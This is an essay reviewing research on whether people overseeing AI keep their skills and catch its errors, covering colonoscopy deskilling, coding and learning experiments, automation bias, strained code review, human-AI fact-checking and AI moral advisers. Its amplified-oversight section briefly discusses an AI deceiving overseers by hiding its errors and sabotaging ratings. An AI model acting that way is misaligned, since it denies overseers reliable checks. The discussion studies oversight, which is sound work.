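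*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticism of the study, including differences between the patients, missing inspection times and the small number of doctors. It also notes that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had really lost skill. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop only just missed the usual threshold for significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline, but the doctors found too few of them for the study to rule out a fall of a fifth.

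### Did the doctors lose skill or effort?

Marcin Romańczyk, who helped run the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance. In the paper, he and his colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. If that is the explanation, these doctors could still recognise adenomas but were not searching as hard for them. The distinction doesn't help a patient whose adenoma is missed, but attention should be quicker to restore than knowledge.

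In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterward. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

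Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once AI is gone. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced ones were on average about 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, called a three-year study in which unaided detection held steady "a reassuring signal," but Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss there too.

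The Polish arrangement is the more relevant of the two to oversight, because people who check an AI system usually keep working with it. Even if doctors would regain their skills a few months after giving up the system, that would be little help to a hospital that keeps using it.

### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on learning a new skill. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. A random half got a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic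 describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. The Decoder estimated from their chart that the averages were roughly 50% with AI and 65% without. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily have been chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not.

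The gap was widest on debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors in code. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which is probably how they learned.

Some people used the AI and learned a good deal anyway. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
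|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

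Programmers who questioned the AI about the code after it was written scored more than twice as high on the quiz as those who just had the AI write everything. The two groups otherwise worked in nearly the same way, and the questioning group took only four and a half minutes longer. This is encouraging, but the comparison includes only six people. Participants also chose their own approach, so those curious enough to ask why the code works might have scored well anyway.

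A programmer using a chat assistant must at least think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which edit files themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers some support for this. People who let an agent's changes through automatically tended to understand the resulting code less well, even after controlling for background ability, while those who reviewed each file's changes tended to understand it better. These are only correlations, so people who already understood the code may have found it easier to review.

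### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had it.

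That gap was probably too large. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak solvers from the group without AI but kept weak solvers who had copied the AI's answers. Their second experiment screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%).

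Liu and colleagues also found that people who had used AI gave up more easily. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for those who had not used it. The difference in the second fractions experiment was small enough to be due to chance. Participants received a flat fee and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so they had less reason to persist than someone checking a drug dose.

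One good experiment, however, suggests that using AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

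The experiments differ in what people did with the effort they saved. Liu's participants only had to get through the problems, and Shen and Tamkin told theirs to hurry. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same limited time to study, told them a test was coming and paid them partly by their performance. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and looking things up. About 61% of those who used it worked with it much as they would with a tutor. The 9% who mostly had it do the work handed in good essays but had lost their advantage a week later.

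AI can help people learn if they have the motivation and the time, but ordinary work often provides neither. An insurance examiner with 100 claims to review in a day has no time to ask the AI to explain its conclusions. Students working unsupervised may not ask for explanations either. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that students now finish online maths problems faster if AI can solve them, and remember less of the material in later supervised tests. The study did not randomise access to AI, but students sped up only when they were unsupervised, which is consistent with their using AI.

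The design of the AI also matters. In a school experiment summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did worse alone than students who had practised without one, while a version built to guide them largely avoided the harm. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They outperformed the control group even in sessions without the guidance. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which drafting with AI improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that pattern is common, working with AI will do least to improve the skills of the people expected to become the next overseers.

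Two often-cited studies deserve less weight. Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people linked frequent AI use with more cognitive offloading and weaker critical thinking. But a survey can't establish which came first, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The other study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, used EEG to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. *Brainrot* (2026) says of a four-month study, apparently this one, that AI users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels." It's hard to know what neural underperformance would be. People's brains should be less active when ChatGPT does some of the work, and lower activity doesn't show how well they would write without it.

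### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Defenders of AI reply that offloading frees people for harder work. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* makes this argument about medical tasks such as documentation, billing and scheduling, which few patients need their doctor to be good at. The argument has some support from history, since most people no longer remember phone numbers and manage well without them memorized. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly goes against the fear of deskilling.

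The reply is right about many skills, but it fails for those a person needs to notice that the machine has gone wrong. If a phone stores the wrong number, the owner finds out when a stranger answers, even without having memorised the right one. If an AI system overlooks an adenoma, the patient goes home and the mistake may not come to light for years. Only a doctor who could have found the adenoma herself could catch it. Skills like hers are the most worth keeping, because people use them to detect failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

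Shen and Tamkin apply much the same test to programming. They expect remembering the exact syntax of a command to matter less as AI writes more code. An overseer still has to read code to verify it, understand the concepts to judge its design, and debug it to find why it fails. Yet the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in debugging.

Their result also casts doubt on whether people can keep the important skills while handing the rest of the work to AI. The group without AI learned to debug by fixing the mistakes they made while writing code, the part of the job that had seemed dispensable. A trainee who skips routine work to concentrate on oversight may never learn how things go wrong. Perhaps she could study errors directly, as pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator, but somebody would have to provide and pay for practice that used to come free with routine work.

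### How long the loss lasts

Liu's participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterward, so the study didn't measure whether the harm lasts until the next morning or builds up with daily use.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session, they worked first alone, then in conversation with an AI, then alone again with new items. The AI helped while they were using it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy just after using it was 15.3% lower than at the start of the month, while their accuracy before using it in each session had not changed significantly. They seem to have partly recovered between sessions, which would fit with the Norwegian colonoscopy results and the idea that people lose effort or attention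 before they lose skill. But the evidence is weak because each unaided test had only a handful of items.

There is very little evidence on effects beyond a few months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after working with AI. No experiment has followed people through years of daily use, or measured how long an expert takes to regain a lapsed skill. Remedies are also at an early stage. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how learners were using AI kept their unaided scores close to, but not above, those of people who had never had AI.

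Only experienced people can hope to recover lost skills. The Polish doctors had practised for more than 27 years on average, so whatever they lost, they had a high standard to return to. A trainee who never learned to find an adenoma would have to start from the beginning, and she would need a teacher who had learned without AI.

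## Do people assisted by AI still catch its mistakes?

Most overseers will check for mistakes with the AI switched on. A doctor who has kept all her skill at finding adenomas may still miss one because the AI did not mark it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can cause errors of omission, where a person, such as a doctor, misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. It can also cause errors of commission, where a person acts on incorrect output. For example, a pharmacist might approve a dose ten times too large for a child because the system proposed it, even though the child's weight is on the same screen.

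*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians whose AI withheld some of its predictions. Automation bias did less harm overall, but clinicians more often missed conditions that patients had (false negatives). Perhaps some took the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to avoid it afterwards, even when it outperforms them. A good overseer therefore has to doubt the machine in the cases where it is wrong, rather than in every case.

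### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to designers' problems with human operators. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they can only automate the parts of the job they know how to specify. The operator has to do the rest, while also watching the machine and taking control when something unusual happens.

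Automation leaves a plant operator poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. Her skill declines because she no longer controls the process from day to day, and when she has to intervene, she must work out what state the plant is in before she can do anything useful. Monitoring is also difficult, because people struggle to stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the company bought the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than she does, she can hardly check those decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a human least often, may require the most spending on training.

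Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants such as chemical works, and her argument fits some uses of AI better than others. An insurance examiner who approves a hundred proposed decisions a day is busier than someone watching dials, so boredom may be less of a problem. But errors are harder for her to notice, because a wrong decision about a claim can read as smoothly as a right one, while a gauge usually shows when a boiler is failing.

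### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how readily people accept a machine's wrong suggestions. They paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that real language models make, such as taking a number from the wrong year.

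The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Some workers who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone's score came from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

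Having to type in the right figure made a meaningful difference, but the bonus and the first three suggestions did not. Workers with that extra task rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

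But an overseer can't treat the two errors as cancelling out, because accepting a wrong figure defeats the purpose of checking, while rejecting a correct one only wastes some time. It is also surprising that such a small chore had any effect, since the right number was usually in the table in front of participants. Disagreeing with a machine at work often takes far more effort. A pharmacist who doubts a dose may have to phone the doctor and write down her reasons, but she can approve it with a click.

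An accuracy of 68% is not impressive either. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected all of them without looking would have got 57%. Much of the trouble was that workers didn't know the reporting rules, and trying harder would not have fixed that. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the rules.

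Workers' attitudes to AI also predicted how well they caught its mistakes. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful people. Still, Beck and colleagues note that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate it.

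The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people perform worse than they would have alone. Its participants also had no stake in the emissions figures, which may matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found the bias used online workers who had no stake in their tasks or knowledge of them. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

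That is good news for hospitals, but it may not hold in routine work. Experts in a study know that someone is examining their judgment, and they may be less careful on an ordinary day with sixty scans still to read.

### People misjudge their work with AI

Overreliance would be easier to correct if people could tell when they were relying too much on AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, participants solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, so the AI probably helped, although the comparison wasn't randomised.

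Participants also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would solve without them, and their average guess was again about 16.5. They seem to have estimated ChatGPT's score and assumed theirs would be the same. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

The journal version, published in October 2025, covers two experiments with about 500 people in total. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that AI users overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. Many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, which gave them little to judge it by.

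People may judge their unaided ability better than this. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test that they would take without AI. Those who had practised with AI underestimated their scores by about half a question on average, and those who had practised without it by almost one question. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Perhaps people know roughly what they can do alone, but judge their ability less accurately when they share the work with a machine whose reasoning looks like their own.

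People also underestimate how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 20% of a set of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but the actual rate was 38%. A hospital probably shouldn't accept its doctors' estimates of how much they rely on AI without checking them.

### More work than people can review

People also run short of attention when AI produces more work for them to check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have been submitted for checking and accepted into the main code.

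*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at this company between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the starting level. AI may not account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a rise to 1.46 times the earlier level.

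The company as a whole was soon producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The remaining human reviews became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since good code needs no comment. But reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read everything as closely as they used to.

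More faults can slip through when reviewers have more code to check and pay less attention to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team reviews 100 changes a week, 5 of them faulty, and catches 80% of the faults. The team then doubles its output with AI. The new code is just as good, but the busier reviewers catch only 60% of the faults, so the number they miss rises from 1 a week to 4.

Before: 5 faults × 20% missed = 1 fault gets through

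After: 10 faults × 40% missed = 4 faults get through

Output has doubled, and the number of faults that reviewers miss has quadrupled, from one a week to four. To keep that number at one, the reviewers would have had to improve enough to catch 90% of faults while checking twice as much work.

### What flat quality measures can hide

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers accepted, drifted from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If reviewers had begun approving code that obviously didn't work, their colleagues would have had to undo more of it. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

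The merge rate is a very weak measure of how well people review code, because a reviewer who approved everything unread would have a merge rate of 100%. Reverts are more informative, but they reflect only faults that somebody has noticed. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that has become hard to maintain may never be reverted.

Even when people notice faults, the revert rate may barely change. In the invented example, suppose the team always reverts 2 in 100 changes for unrelated reasons, and quickly finds and reverts a quarter of the faults that get through. Its revert rate would rise from 2.25% to 2.5%. A manager would reasonably see that as flat, although four times as many faults were reaching customers.

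He and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also report that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes might mean that developers finally had time to repair old faults or that AI had introduced new ones, and the data don't show which. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other firms may not see the same changes.

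Public software projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who had little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from AI developers and other organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the changes that had one. The gap vanished once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it, and the finding doesn't show that everyone who uses AI escapes review.

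### Using AI to check AI

AI could also supply some of the attention that people lack. AI safety researchers call this amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work by AI systems that they could not judge unaided. Researchers want this particularly because developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell when an answer only looks good, training will reward such answers.

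*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several methods, including AI critics, which point out flaws in another system's work, and debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In principle, debate could let that person settle questions they could not have answered on their own, much as a juror can follow two expert witnesses without being an expert.

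The results so far are mixed. In its review of the field, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate has helped only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran experiments on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users and asked people to judge whether each was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

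The AI's verdicts were correct for 87.7% of the sentences. People working alone were correct for 75.1%, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, with 71.3% correct against the AI's 60.5%. The researchers therefore used the human vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest. This combination was correct for 89.3% of the sentences, more than either the people or the AI.

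### Which kinds of help cause overreliance

Jain and colleagues then gave people the AI's help with those difficult sentences. This might easily have made people's judgments worse, because the AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was helping. The researchers compared an unassisted group with groups that saw different parts of the AI's work. They then separated the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had got wrong.

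| What people saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | No clear effect |
| The verdict alone | Helped | No clear effect |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | Helped | Did harm |
| Quotations, reasoning and the verdict | Helped | Did harm |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

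When the AI judged a sentence correctly, the fullest explanation helped people most. Shown the quotations, reasoning and verdict, they judged 86% of those sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But this explanation was also among the most harmful when the AI was wrong, and overall it produced no clear gain. People still find a well-argued case for a wrong answer persuasive. A confidence score also seems to have made them more willing to accept a verdict, even though every score they saw on these sentences was low.

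Only the search results with selected quotations clearly raised overall accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw these results got 79.3% correct when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, which is about the same as the 61.5% for people working alone. The AI found the relevant passages, which was the tedious part of the job, and people still had to decide what the passages showed.

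When the AI argued both sides, people didn't over-rely on it, but they weren't helped either, possibly because they ignored the debate. The debate put about twice as much text on the screen as the next longest form of assistance, and the researchers hadn't trained their AI to debate. A better version might help more.

Jain and colleagues had more people judge the difficult sentences with the quotations, then combined their votes with the AI's confident verdicts. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3%. Some of the people judging had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the accuracy may be overstated.

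With practice, individuals working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right in a later round, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners can apparently hinder people who have learned the task.

### When a person and an AI do better together

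People and an AI can outperform either alone only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which to believe. The study by Jain and colleagues met both conditions, because people did better on the difficult sentences and the AI's confidence was a fairly reliable guide to which sentences those were. When the sentences were not divided between people and the AI on that basis, even people with AI help did not surpass the AI. An earlier review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which the study cites, found that combinations are more likely to succeed where people alone outperform the AI.

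*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, across a range of tasks, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have been 8.9 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Simply combining the judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 points. As AI improves, that 8.9% will probably shrink, unless people improve too or get better help.

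The best result in the fact-checking experiments raises a more serious safety problem, because it left about 85% of the sentences to the AI with no human check. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident, so more than half would never have reached a person.

That may be acceptable for checking facts, but an AI system trying to deceive its overseers would have no reason to mark its deceptions as doubtful. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems might sabotage the rating process, and give this as a reason to keep people involved. Nobody has shown that their method, which works when an AI is honestly uncertain, would also work against deliberate concealment.

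The researchers also needed careful human raters to supply the correct answers against which they scored everyone. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI overtakes the experts. A reviewer who disagrees with the machine may then be the only person who has noticed its mistake, or she may be wrong, and her employer will have no independent way to tell which.

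## Can an AI adviser improve a person's decisions without making them?

In many of the decisions that people now take to chatbots, the best choice depends partly on what the person values, whereas a drug dose or an emissions figure is right or wrong whoever checks it. An adviser could lead someone to a sensible decision that isn't really her own, and no measure of accuracy would reveal it. The worry is about authenticity, the part of autonomy that requires a person's values and motives to be her own.

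Philosophers were designing two kinds of AI adviser for such decisions before most people had used a chatbot. One works out a recommendation from the person's values, while the other asks questions and leaves the reasoning to the person.

### Two advisers and one dilemma

Suppose Nora's father has dementia and lives alone. He has twice left the gas on, but he wants to stay in his own house. Nora has to choose between moving him into a care home and paying a carer to visit every day.

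Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that would tell Nora what to do if she wants to live by her own principles. Savulescu had earlier proposed a similar system with Hannah Maslen. Nora would use such an adviser in four steps:

1. She tells it what she values. In Savulescu and Maslen's version, she ranks values from a list. In Giubilini and Savulescu's, she could answer questions from which the software works out her principles, or pick a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had programmed.
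2. The adviser gathers the facts that bear on those values, such as accident rates, fees and inspection reports.
3. It compares the options.
4. It recommends one, or ranks them all by how well they fit her values, and she decides whether to follow the advice.

Giubilini and Savulescu don't give a formula for the third step, but a weighted average would be a simple one. Say Nora gives her father's safety a weight of 0.5, his wishes 0.3 and time with her children 0.2. With invented scores out of 10, the sums might be:

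Care home: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7

Daily carer: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.5

The adviser recommends the care home. If Nora had swapped the weights for safety and her father's wishes, the carer would have scored 7.1 and the care home 5.3. Her answers in the first step almost entirely determine the recommendation, and she gave them before she had thought hard about either option.

This design works best for someone who knows what she wants and lacks only information. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a person who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where a bin's contents will go. Nora, however, doesn't yet know how much her father's wishes should count against his safety.

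Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an adviser that starts without any list of values. Nora has to offer a solution first. If she says that her father should go into a home because he isn't safe alone, the adviser tests her reasoning from several directions:

- **Evidence:** Does she know whether people with dementia have fewer accidents in care homes?
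- **Concepts:** Does "safe" mean only free from injury, or also free from fear and loneliness?
- **Logic:** Last year she accepted his refusal of an operation because it was his life. Why do his wishes count for less now?
- **Ethical plausibility:** Is she aware of how other people and the main ethical theories would judge her reason?
- **Her own state:** She slept for four hours last night. Is this a good time to decide?

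Nora might keep her original answer, or she might realise that what frightens her is the gas, and that an electric cooker would remove most of the danger. Once she has decided, the adviser can also help her carry out the decision. The first adviser might have suggested a new cooker too, but Nora would have learned less about her own reasons.

### Is a questioner really neutral?

Lara and Deckers raise two objections to the adviser that recommends what to do. First, it leaves the user too passive, since she need not understand how her values lead to its conclusion, and if it stopped working she might decide little better than before. Second, it takes her values as fixed. She could change how she ranks them at any time, but they doubt she would if she thought a reliable machine had endorsed her decision. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledged that their system might encourage deference more than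 reflection.

Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that their adviser will sometimes recommend something its user finds unacceptable, which should make her reconsider. A committed utilitarian, who believes in doing the most good overall, might learn that her principles require her to give away half her income. She could then decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. But this only works when the advice is surprising. If Nora already leans towards the care home, being advised to choose it gives her no reason to reconsider her weights.

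The questioning adviser is less neutral than it looks, however. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", contains a factual claim that Nora would have to check. An adviser that asked ten questions about accidents and one about loneliness would also steer her, even if every question was fair. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, but they don't explain how to tell when a set of questions is balanced.

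They also hope that the system will be more persuasive than human advisers, partly because developers could match its manner to the user's personality and so increase her trust. This is hard to reconcile with their promise that users' decisions will be "completely theirs". Someone who changes her mind because the system's manner resembles her own has not been persuaded by its argument. Giubilini and Savulescu likewise hope that their adviser might become a persuader. They would also have experts build in basic moral limits, so it would not work from the user's values alone.

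Both papers are proposals without experiments. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues indirectly supports leaving the conclusion to the user, since people did better with relevant quotations and didn't become less accurate when the AI was wrong. But conversation alone doesn't guarantee learning. In the month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues, people discussed news items with an AI and later judged new ones less accurately without it.

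### The objection that judgment withers

Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* examines the fear that people who hand over their reasoning will lose the ability to reason for themselves. He takes the argument from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage* (2014). Carr was replying to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do more things without thinking about them. On this view, if software handles trivial decisions, people should have more attention for important ones.

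Carr thinks people won't get this benefit, because relying on software weakens the abilities they were supposed to save for better uses. Part of his evidence is the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they have to work for them. In an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries across a river without letting cannibals eat them. Some had software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and they were faster at first. But those without this help later solved the puzzle more efficiently, and eight months afterwards they remembered better how to solve it.

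Danaher accepts that unused abilities probably decline, but he doesn't think this alone makes AI assistance a mistake. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests a budget. He has stopped keeping track himself, and he now saves more. He also points to research suggesting that poverty uses up mental capacity, so an assistant that took over some of the burden could leave a poor person with more capacity to think. His rule is to avoid assistance when the task is worth doing for its own sake, the loss of ability would be widespread, and the practical benefit is slight.

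The rule is sensible for budgeting but gives little guidance in Nora's case. Working out what she owes her father is probably worth doing for its own sake, but good advice could also spare him a serious accident, and the rule doesn't settle cases where the benefit and the loss are both large. Danaher deliberately leaves moral decisions to another paper. Lara and Deckers apply the objection to moral decisions, citing the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that people who delegate such decisions will lose confidence in making their own.

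Erler and Müller reply that not every decision is worth making oneself. Their example, Theodore, wants to invest for retirement but doesn't want to master investing. He can reasonably leave most of the choices to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spend his time on something he enjoys. But they don't extend this argument to serious moral choices. Someone who always deferred to a machine on such choices, and could only repeat its reasons when asked to justify herself, would have failed to develop an important part of herself.

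Their other reply is that people can override advice, or accept it only after considering the reasons for it. In that case, the adviser might enrich a person's moral thinking, as a wise friend would. This is true of someone who does consider the reasons. But Nora may rarely reject a recommendation even though she is free to, and people in Jain's experiments were too ready to accept a wrong verdict when the AI also gave its reasoning.

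A distinction Danaher borrows from the scientist David Krakauer suggests a better test. Skilled abacus users can calculate well without an abacus because they have learned to picture one, whereas a calculator leaves its user with no such skill. The adviser has worked like an abacus if Nora asks herself its questions when she faces another hard choice in five years, and like a calculator if she can't begin without her phone.

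### When the adviser counts as part of the mind

The objection would lose much of its force if the adviser were part of Nora's own mind. The extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in *The Extended Mind* (1998), allows for this. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while another person, Inga, recalls it from memory. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks.

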